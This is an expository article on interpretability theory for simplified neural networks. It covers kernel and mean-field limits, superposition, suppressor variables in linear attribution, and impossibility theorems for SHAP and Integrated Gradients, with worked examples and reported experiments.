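# Provable guarantees and impossibility results for interpretability methods in simplified neural networks

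## What is a provable guarantee for an interpretability method?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and training adjusts the weights that connect one layer to the next. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation, but can rarely tell from them why the network gave a particular answer. The field of interpretability tries to explain this, using methods that trace an output to parts of the input, to training examples, or to internal features. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this sentence is in French".

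Researchers mostly judge interpretability methods by experiment. A provable guarantee is instead a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a method returns the right answer or comes within a stated error of it. An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a certain kind can do this. Large trained networks are mostly too complicated for such proofs, so the theorems concern networks simple enough to analyse.

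### Three tasks

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applications from income, debt and age. Feature attribution scores each feature, here meaning a raw input coordinate, for its part in one prediction. A rejected applicant might learn that debt contributed most to the rejection. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. A related family of methods instead scores the $n$ training examples to find which ones influenced the prediction.

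A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's hidden activations. Alain and Bengio (2018) trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. High accuracy can partly reflect the probe's own capacity, so later studies, including *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), use networks with random weights for comparison.

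Feature recovery is the task of finding directions in activation space that represent properties of the input, using only the activation vectors and without naming the properties in advance. In a million activation vectors from one layer of a language model, one direction might represent "is in French" and another "mentions a dog", with each vector a mixture of many such directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a one-hidden-layer network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few active hidden units. The hidden units' output directions serve as candidate features.

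### Four simplified settings

**Linear models and deep linear networks.** A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A deep linear network is a stack of layers with the nonlinear steps removed:

$$y(x)=w^\top x \qquad\text{and}\qquad y(x)=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x .$$

Multiplying out the matrices on the right gives a single linear map, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. They change how it learns, because the output now depends on products of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues that, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a suitable starting point, the network learns the strongest patterns linking input to output first and the weaker ones later. Neither model can represent interactions between inputs, such as "debt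 matters only when income is low", because raising debt by a thousand dollars has the same effect on the score at every income.

**The kernel regime.** The next two settings let the width $m$ of the hidden layers go to infinity. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, a straight-line approximation around the random starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the network throughout training:

$$y(x;\theta)\approx y(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta y(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

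This is linear in the weights $\theta$ but nonlinear in the input $x$. The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta y(x)^\top\nabla_\theta y(x')$, measures how far a training step on example $x'$ moves the output at $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as the hidden layers widen, this kernel converges to a fixed function at the start of training and then stays there. For least-squares training, the kernel, the training data and the starting function determine the network's predictions, much as in older kernel methods.

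A network can learn while its kernel stays fixed. According to *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024), each hidden weight moves by about $1/m$, and the signal into each hidden neuron by about $1/\sqrt m$. The output adds up $m$ of these shifts and divides by $\sqrt m$, which leaves a change that doesn't shrink with width. The network can therefore fit its data even though each neuron barely changes. But this setting leaves out feature learning. Theorists disagree about how to define it, but as Simon and colleagues point out, all of them require hidden activations to change during training, which doesn't happen in this limit.

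**The mean-field regime.** Here the output is an average over neurons, and in the limit a probability distribution $\rho$ replaces the list of neurons:

$$y(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_*(x;\theta_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\int\sigma_*(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

The term $\sigma_*(x;\theta_i)$ is the contribution of one neuron with weights $\theta_i$. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved that under ordinary training, the distribution $\rho$ approximately follows the solution of a differential equation. Their proof requires small training steps, a width far above the number of weights per neuron, and a fresh example at every step. In one of their simulations, with 800 neurons and 40 inputs, histograms of the trained weights closely matched the equation's solution. Later work extended the idea to deep networks, and Atanasov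 and colleagues report that image and language networks come close to this kind of infinite-width limit at practical widths. Because $\rho$ describes the whole population of neurons, it doesn't identify individual neurons or capture the random variation between finite networks.

A single multiplier connects the two limits. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) multiplies the average above by a factor $\alpha$, and each neuron's weights then move at a rate proportional to $1/\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the mean-field regime, and $\alpha=\sqrt m$ gives the kernel regime, with the $1/\sqrt m$ movement described earlier. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 demonstration in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. The neurons grow and cluster around the three target directions at $\alpha=0.1$, but barely move at $\alpha=30$, although the error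 still falls.

**The toy superposition model.** The last setting concerns a single layer and has no training in its definition. The activations are a weighted sum of $d$ feature directions in a space of only $m$ dimensions:

$$h=Wf=\sum_{i=1}^d f_i\,w_i,\qquad m<d .$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up others that are active on the same input. This error is called interference. It does less harm when the features are sparse, meaning only a few ($k$ out of $d$) are active on any one input.

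*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, which packs two features into one dimension as $h=f_1-f_2$. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). Applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to $h$ gives a reading of $f_1$, and applying it to $-h$ gives a reading of $f_2$. Both readings are exact unless both features are on, in which case $h=0$, the same as when both are off.

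This model assumes a fixed list of features that are added together, and it leaves out what later layers do with them. Some quantities in trained language models also lie along curves, which a single direction can't represent.

### How to read a theorem

The two-feature example shows why the wording of a guarantee matters. Whether its one-dimensional layer can hold two readable features depends on what "readable" means. The ReLU reading recovers a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p=0.01$. The best linear reading recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. No decoder can be right on every input, because "both on" and "both off" produce the same activation.

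The 99% figure is an average-case claim. It holds for a particular distribution of inputs and would change with a different one. The last statement is a worst-case claim because it requires success on every permitted input, so a single collision disproves it. Most theory of how networks train is average-case. Simon and colleagues describe the field as preferring accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds.

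Existence claims are weaker because they don't imply that training would find the network they describe. For example, Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 theorem by Hänni and colleagues about networks that compute the AND of every pair among $d$ yes-or-no features. It states that, for a fixed number of active features, there exist one-layer networks from which a linear map can read all these ANDs to a chosen accuracy. The required width grows only as $\log^8 d$, but for a million features $\log_2^8 d$ is already about 25 billion.

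An impossibility result, by contrast, needs only one bad network to refute a claim about all networks, and that network may be one that nobody would ever train. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that no attribution method can meet several intuitive requirements at once across broad classes of models. Such a result is a good reason to distrust a claim that a method works on every network, but it doesn't settle whether the methods fail on the much narrower set of networks that people use.

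A guarantee also depends on which networks and inputs the theorem covers. The result of Jacot and colleagues applies to fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with random Gaussian starting weights, a finite training set and a bounded training time. Its conclusion holds with probability approaching one as the widths grow, but the theorem doesn't give a width at which the approximation becomes good. Mei and colleagues bound the error at finite width, but only for two-layer networks.

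A guarantee also needs a definition of success. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical term "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer the question. Suppose a probe uses a chatbot's activations at one layer to predict whether it will refuse a request. The estimand is how well refusal can be decoded from that layer. The effect of changing those activations on the refusal is a different estimand, and the probe's accuracy can't determine it, because something in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

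For feature recovery, success usually means that the feature directions are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. This requires more than being able to read the features' values. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two because a decoder can read the values accurately even when several different sets of directions would explain the activations equally well.

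### Theorems and certificates

A theorem about a class of networks holds for every network in the class that meets its assumptions. A certificate is a proof that a computer produces for one trained network. It doesn't require a simplified model of that network, but each new network requires a new certificate.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute certificates for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that are supposed to reproduce its behaviour on their own. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, checks whether any input in a chosen neighbourhood could make the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by more than a set tolerance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits that the researchers had found by testing sample inputs stayed within tolerance across the whole neighbourhood.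 On another dataset, TaxiNet, the figure was 9.5%. The certified circuits all stayed within tolerance, as the method guarantees, and were only slightly larger. Each certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to compute, compared with a quarter of a second for one found by sampling. Verifiers still have difficulty with state-of-the-art models.

The same paper also contains ordinary theorems. One concerns a search that keeps deleting components as long as the circuit still works. For any network and any test of whether a circuit works, an exhaustive version of this search ends with a circuit that breaks if any single component is removed. This doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, because it may still be possible to remove several components together. For example, suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them by exclusive-or, so that the two copies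 of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but it still works if both copies of $x_1$ are removed. The paper also proves that in infinitely many cases the search stops at a circuit with removable parts like these.

### Carrying a result over to real networks

An idealization is an assumption made so that a theorem can be proved, and that real networks satisfy only roughly or not at all. Some idealizations only make the proof easier. Jacot and colleagues, for example, assume a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, but remark that their results don't seem to need smoothness. Other idealizations are essential to the argument. A reader can tell the two kinds apart by finding the step of the proof that uses the idealization and checking whether the conclusion still holds when the assumption is only roughly true. Shi and colleagues apply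 much the same standard to feature-recovery theorems, requiring either that the assumptions hold for the model's activations or that a further result cover the way they fail.

The calculation behind the 99% figure for two features in one dimension uses independence only once, to say that both features are on with probability $p^2$. If they are correlated and are on together with probability $q$, the share of variance recovered becomes $1-q/(p(1-p))$. At $p=0.01$, a mild correlation that makes the overlap ten times as common as under independence lowers the figure from 99% to about 90%. If the features always occur together, the share falls below zero, which means the ReLU reading does worse than guessing the average.

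The matching impossibility claim, that no decoder can tell "both on" from "both off", depends on exact cancellation. If the layer is instead $h=f_1-1.01f_2$, the two cases give $-0.01$ and $0$, which a perfectly precise decoder could tell apart, so the claim no longer holds. But noise in the activations of size 0.1, say, would make the two cases almost indistinguishable again. An impossibility proof can therefore strictly fail the test even though its practical conclusion still holds.

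In the kernel regime, the theorem relies on a straight-line approximation that is good only if the neurons barely move. With $\alpha=\sqrt m$ they move less as the network widens, so the theorem becomes more accurate, but with $\alpha=1$ they move by a similar amount at every width, so widening the network doesn't improve the approximation. A network's width alone is therefore not enough to justify using a kernel theorem on it.

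Both infinite-width settings reflect a broader belief that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and note that nobody has made it precise or proved it. For now, applying an infinite-width theorem to a real network requires either an error bound at finite width or measurements on the network itself.

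## Do the weights of a linear model show which inputs carry information?

In a linear model $y(x)=w^\top x$, raising one input by one unit while the others stay fixed changes the output by that input's weight. But an input can have a large weight and still carry no information about the target, the quantity the model should predict. This can happen even with a perfect model, unlimited data and only two inputs.

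### An uninformative input with a large weight

Suppose a brain-recording experiment has two channels. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus an unrelated disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance (here $d$ is a random quantity, not a number of features):

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d .$$

A model with weights $(1,-1)$ predicts the target $s$ perfectly, because $x_1-x_2=s$. The two weights are equal in magnitude, yet knowing $x_2$ alone doesn't improve a guess about $s$. The model uses $x_2$ only to cancel the disturbance in $x_1$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

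This example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In another example from the paper, two classes differ on average in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, and the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, so the uninformative input gets twice the weight. This is partly because $x_2$, in the units used, varies much less than $x_1$, so cancelling noise in $x_1$ takes a larger weight. Dividing each input by its standard deviation would reduce the weight of $x_2$ to about 0.43 times that of $x_1$, which is still far from zero.

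The opposite mistake is possible too. If $x_1=s$ and $x_2=s+d$, the perfect weights are $(1,0)$, although $x_2$ plainly carries information about $s$.

### From weights to patterns

The correction that Haufe and colleagues propose turns the model around. A linear model computes an estimate $\hat s=w^\top x$ from the inputs. The reverse question is how strongly $\hat s$ shows up in each input:

$$x=a\,\hat s+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\text{ uncorrelated with }\hat s .$$

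The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. To find it, shift the inputs so that their averages are zero, multiply both sides by $\hat s$ and average. The right side becomes $a\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)$, because the $\varepsilon$ term vanishes. The left side is $\mathbb E[x\,x^\top]w=\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)} .$$

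In the first example, let $s$ and $d$ be independent, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$. Then $x_1$ has variance $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2$, while the variance of $x_2$ and the covariance of the two inputs both equal $\sigma_d^2$. With weights $(1,-1)$, the two entries of $\Sigma_x w$ are

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)=\sigma_s^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)-\operatorname{Var}(x_2)=0,$$

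and dividing by $\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)=\sigma_s^2$ gives $(1,0)$. The weights $(1,2)$ also turn into a pattern proportional to $(1,0)$. In the reversed example, the weights $(1,0)$ become $(1,1)$, which correctly marks both inputs as containing $s$.

The formula gives a unique pattern for every linear model, but the pattern identifies the informative inputs only if the model is good. In the first example, a model with weights $(1,0)$ ignores $x_2$. Its output, $s+d$, still correlates with $x_2$, and if $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, the pattern is $(1,\tfrac12)$. The correction therefore gives a substantial score to an input that carries no information and that the model doesn't use.

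A least-squares fit avoids this problem. Its weights are $w=\Sigma_x^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)$, with $y$ now standing for the target, so

$$\Sigma_x w=\operatorname{Cov}(x,y).$$

This holds for any data distribution with finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix. An input then scores zero exactly when it is uncorrelated with the target. But the formula no longer depends on the model, so anyone could compute the same scores from the data without training anything. Brain researchers still use the correction on trained decoders. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it because raw weights are often nonzero for sources with no relevant signal.

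### Which attribution methods score a suppressor?

Reading off weights is only one attribution method. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many others do on a slightly more general problem. The target $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1=z+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2 ,$$

where the noise terms are Gaussian with standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. Up to a common factor, the best possible classifier has weights

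$$w=\left(1,\;-c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right).$$

So the suppressor gets a non-zero weight whenever $c\neq0$, and that weight can be arbitrarily large if $\sigma_2$ is small. The earlier weights $(1,-1)$ correspond to $c=1$ and equal noise levels.

Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs near one data point and reports the linear model's weights. SHAP divides an output among the inputs by revealing them one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. The following results for the suppressor hold for every $c\neq0$.

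| Method | Score of $x_2$ | What the method measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, gradient, LIME | Non-zero | Change in the output when this input alone changes |
| Partial dependence, Integrated Gradients, SHAP with inputs treated as independent | Non-zero | Change in the output as this input moves from a baseline or average |
| Counterfactual explanation | Non-zero | Smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision |
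| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Non-zero | Extra error when the model loses this input |
| SHAP with conditional averages | Non-zero | Change in the expected output on learning this input |
| M-plot, FIRM | Zero | How the average output varies with this input in real data |
| Pattern | Zero | Covariance of this input with the output |
| PatternAttribution, Shapley values of $R^2$ on the full model | Zero | Weight multiplied by the input's relation to the target |

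"Non-zero" doesn't always mean positive, and for the methods that explain single predictions the score can vanish at particular points, such as $x_2=0$.

Partial dependence and the M-plot both plot the average output against one input, here $x_2$. Partial dependence averages over $x_1$ as though it were unrelated to $x_2$, which leaves $-c\,(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)\,x_2$. The M-plot averages only over the values of $x_1$ that occur with the given $x_2$. Their mean is $+c\,(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)\,x_2$, which cancels the negative term, so the M-plot is zero.

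SHAP with conditional averages takes account of the correlation but still gives the suppressor a nonzero score. Revealing $x_2$ first doesn't change the expected output, but revealing it after $x_1$ generally does, because the model can then remove noise. SHAP averages over both orders, so some of that change remains in the score.

Researchers also use pixel flipping and permutation importance to check whether other methods' explanations are faithful to the model. With the weights scaled as above, deleting the suppressor $x_2$ raises the squared error by $c^2\sigma_1^2$, the variance of the noise it was cancelling. Shuffling its values raises the error by twice that. A method that highlights $x_2$ will therefore pass these checks.

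### Explaining the model or the data

A defender of weights can reply that the weight of $-1$ on $x_2$ correctly describes the model, since changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. This seems right, and it means that "is this input important?" combines at least two questions. One is how the model's output responds to the input, and the other is whether the input, taken alone, carries information about the target.

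Weights, gradients, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals answer the first question. LIME does too, to the extent that its linear fit is accurate. Pixel flipping and permutation importance also describe the model, but they measure its accuracy rather than its output. The covariance between each input and the target answers the second question, at least for linear relationships. Pattern, M-plots and FIRM describe how the model's output varies with an input in real data, which answers the second question only if the model cancels the noise.

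*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between different senses in which an input can be irrelevant. In the first example, $x_2$ by itself carries no information about $s$, and intervening on it wouldn't change $s$. But $x_2$ is highly relevant once $x_1$ is known. If $x_1=3$, then $s$ is still uncertain, and learning that $x_2=2$ shows that $s=1$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces this to collider bias, a statistical association that appears between two unrelated causes when their common effect is known.

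Even "the model uses $x_2$" is ambiguous. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that the output of such a perfect model is statistically independent of the suppressor. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels change and the output stays the same, but editing one channel alone changes the output.

Treating a non-zero weight as evidence that an input is itself informative about the target can cause harm. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease and has a different baseline in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model will put weight on sex to subtract the baseline, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. In hiring, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute doesn't show whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from other inputs. A high score on a watermark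 is similarly ambiguous, because a watermark that acts purely as a suppressor is not a learned shortcut (*Feature salience*, 2026).

### A benchmark with a known answer

How large these errors are in practice depends on the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) measured them on artificial images where the informative pixels are known. The study generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, a disturbance occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper-right corner therefore had no relation to the class, but a linear classifier could use it to cancel the disturbance in the upper left.

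Each method's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen informative pixel above a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At the strongest signal level, where the classifiers were almost always right, Pattern, FIRM and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, with SHAP in between.

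These figures measure success at the second question only, because the correct answers come from the data. A map that matched the classifier's weights exactly would lose marks for that match. LIME's low score therefore shows that users will often be wrong if they read its map as a guide to where the class information lies, but it doesn't show that LIME misdescribes the classifier. The best-scoring methods also have a weakness, because their maps for single images barely resembled those images and seemed to reflect mainly the statistics of the whole dataset.

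### Linearity or correlation?

A linear model fitted by least squares can give a nonzero weight to an input uncorrelated with the target only if some inputs are correlated with each other. If no two inputs are correlated, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal and each weight equals $\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,y)/\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$, so an input uncorrelated with the target gets a weight of zero.

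This suggests whitening the inputs, which means replacing them with uncorrelated mixtures of equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance (2026)* examines this remedy. In the first example, if $s$ and $d$ both have variance 1, one standard form of whitening replaces $x_2$ with $(3x_2-x_1)/\sqrt5=(2d-s)/\sqrt5$. The new input gets a weight of about $-0.45$ and correlates with $s$, so the weight is no longer misleading, but it now applies to a mixture of both channels.

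Nonlinear models can have suppressors even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Let $x_1=s+d^2$ and $x_2=d$, with $d$ symmetric around zero. The inputs are uncorrelated and the best linear model ignores $x_2$, but the nonlinear model $x_1-x_2^2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Suppression is possible here because the inputs are statistically dependent.

With fully independent inputs there is no shared noise to cancel, but some inputs may be informative only in combination. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips where the target is whether they differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it. Each coin should surely get a non-zero score, so when inputs interact, a non-zero score isn't always a false positive just because the input is unrelated to the target on its own.

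Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the covariance correction to nonlinear models. (Impossibility theorems about what attributions can reveal of such models are a separate matter.) Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one prediction, as LIME does, and then applies the correction using training data from the same neighbourhood. Their worked example is

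$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,$$

with the sign of $s_1s_2$ as the target. The function $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$ equals $s_1s_2$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\;s_1,\;s_1-s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ almost always gets a non-zero score. After the correction, its score is proportional to

$$w_1-w_2+w_3=s_2-s_1+(s_1-s_2)=0 .$$

The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it is exact only when the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small Gaussian neighbourhood, the inputs become nearly uncorrelated with equal variances, and the correction leaves all the weights unchanged, including the suppressor's. As in the coin example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each unrelated to the target on their own, so scoring them but not $x_3$ is correct only if the question is which inputs contain the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$.

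The experimental results are mixed. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the researchers measured the distance between each method's scores and the true lesions, where lower is better. For image patches with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal's average distance was 0.102, compared with 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for Integrated Gradients. For all patches, its average was 0.166, slightly better than LIME's 0.171 but much worse than Integrated Gradients' 0.101. Even among PatternLocal's high-scoring patches, about 83% of the total score fell outside the lesions. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on separate validation images where the lesions were known, which a user with real scans usually couldn't do.

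## Can attribution scores reveal how a nonlinear model will behave?

In a linear model, a rejected loan applicant can use the weight on income to calculate exactly how much a raise would increase their score. In a nonlinear model, the effect of the same raise can vary with current income, so the applicant needs to know how the model responds near their own income. This question is only about the model, so an input that only cancels noise in another, like the suppressors above, counts as much as any other. People often try to answer it with scores from two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both compare the model's output for the applicant with its output at a baseline, which may be far from the applicant's inputs.

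### Two methods and the axioms they share

Let $f$ be a model with $p$ inputs, $x$ the data point to explain and $X$ a baseline point. SHAP usually draws $X$ at random from the training data and keeps each input at its baseline value until its turn to be revealed. Averaged over all orders, the effect of revealing input $j$ is

$$\Phi_j^{\text{SHAP}}=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\;\mathbb E_X\big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}},X_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

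Here $S$ is the set of inputs revealed before $j$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before it. Integrated Gradients usually has one fixed baseline, such as a black image. It moves all the inputs together along a straight line from $X$ to $x$ and adds up the gradient on the way:

$$\Phi_j^{\text{IG}}=\mathbb E_X\Big[(x_j-X_j)\int_0^1\partial_j f\big(X+\alpha(x-X)\big)\,d\alpha\Big].$$

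SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree. For $f=x_1^2x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, SHAP gives each input $\tfrac12$, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of $\tfrac23$ and $x_2$ a score of $\tfrac13$.

In both cases the scores add up to 1, which is the change in output from the baseline. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_X f(X).$$

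SHAP always satisfies it, and Integrated Gradients does if the model is continuously differentiable. Most people approximate SHAP with KernelSHAP, a sampling method that matches the exact scores only in the limit of infinitely many samples (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

The other shared axiom is linearity, which means that the scores of a sum of models are the sum of their scores. Suppose a model has no interactions, so that $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Both methods also give zero to any input that the model ignores, and together these properties fix the scores completely:

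$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E_X f_j(X_j).$$

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) includes this consequence in its definition of linearity. For an additive model, the definition requires input $j$ to get the same score that $f_j$ would get as a model on its own.

In a linear model, the formula becomes $w_j(x_j-\mathbb E X_j)$, so an input equal to its baseline average scores zero, however large its weight. A zero score therefore doesn't mean that changing the input would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

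### One score, two slopes

Nonlinear models allow a worse mistake. Take a single input $t$, with the baseline at $t=0$ and the point to explain at $t=1$, and compare two models:

$$f_{\text{up}}(t)=t,\qquad f_{\text{down}}(t)=\begin{cases}3t & t<\tfrac12\\ 2-t & t\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the point, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in each. But at $t=1$ the first model is increasing and the second is decreasing, so an applicant who takes the positive score as advice to raise the input would be wrong about the second model.

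The second model's score can take any value while its behaviour near $t=1$ stays the same. If the left-hand piece has slope $b$ instead of 3, and still meets the other piece at $t=\tfrac12$, the score is $(b-1)/2$. Averaging over many baselines doesn't help. If the baselines are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $f_{\text{up}}$ and the second model with $b=7$ both score $\tfrac12$.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

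Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen at any data point. Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves as input $j$ moves within a distance $r$ of its current value while the other inputs stay fixed. The two candidate behaviours are $g_0$ (say, rising) and $g_1$ (falling). The user applies a test $h$, which takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting $g_0$.

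Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of models that the user considers possible, and let $\mathcal F_0$ and $\mathcal F_1$ contain the models in $\mathcal F$ that follow $g_0$ and $g_1$ near $x$. The quality of the test is its specificity and sensitivity:

$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest chance of keeping $g_0$ among all the models that follow it. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of rejecting $g_0$ among all the models that follow $g_1$. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $\tau$ gets a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem states that scores can't improve on this trade-off:

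$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

This holds for every complete and linear method, every test that uses only its scores, and every choice of $x$, $j$, $r$, baseline, $g_0$ and $g_1$ that meets two conditions. First, the baseline must sometimes put input $j$ outside the interval of radius $r$; a single training example outside the interval is enough. Second, the model class must contain functions that match $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition when $g_0$ and $g_1$ are piecewise linear, because such networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function exactly.

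The worst case therefore ranges over every setting of the weights that gives the right behaviour near $x$. This includes networks that training would never produce, and even networks that fit the data badly. The data point and the baseline stay fixed, so the result doesn't rely on choosing an awkward point.

The proof generalises the example above. The constructed model uses only input $j$, so the other inputs score zero. The model follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval and continues as a straight line on each side. Input $j$ has score $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E f_j(X_j)$. Changing the slope of an outer line changes the second term but not the first, so a suitable slope gives any desired score. We can therefore construct one model that follows $g_0$ and another that follows $g_1$, both with all scores equal to zero. The test receives the same scores for both models and rejects with the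 same probability $t$, so its specificity is at most $1-t$ and its sensitivity is at most $t$.

The proof relies on changing the model far from $x$, which changes the attribution scores through the baseline but doesn't change the answer to the user's question. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which depends only on the model near $x$. For any one model that is differentiable at $x$, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input, but how small they must be depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with a single radius for a whole class of models. This needs a further condition because, for any radius, a flat model and a model with a bump inside that radius can both have zero gradient at $x$.

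Failure in the worst case might still be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues analyse some very simple models, including $f(t)=at^2-t$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The point to explain is $t=1$, and the baseline has mean zero and $\mathbb E X^2$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. (The published proposition omits the zero mean, but the calculation uses it.) The slope at $t=1$ is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a>\tfrac12$. The score is $a(1-\mathbb E X^2)-1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds a threshold greater than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign whenever $a$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. This percentage depends on the family of models and the distribution of $a$.

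### Tests on trained networks

The 2022 paper also reports experiments with small ReLU networks trained on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wine measurements, and convolutional networks trained on three sets of small images. The researchers trained ten networks for each dataset. For 20 test examples, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores could predict if raising the input would give a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

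SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, three local methods did much better: the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the data point. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

The test of direction was somewhat unfair to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because it used the sign of the score. Even in a linear model, the score $w_j(x_j-X_j)$ changes sign when $x_j$ drops below the baseline $X_j$. Dividing the score by $x_j-X_j$ would have removed this problem. The sign change may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was the minimum value of each input, since $x_j-X_j$ is then never negative. The experiments therefore show that a common way of reading the scores fails on these networks, but another way might have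 worked better.

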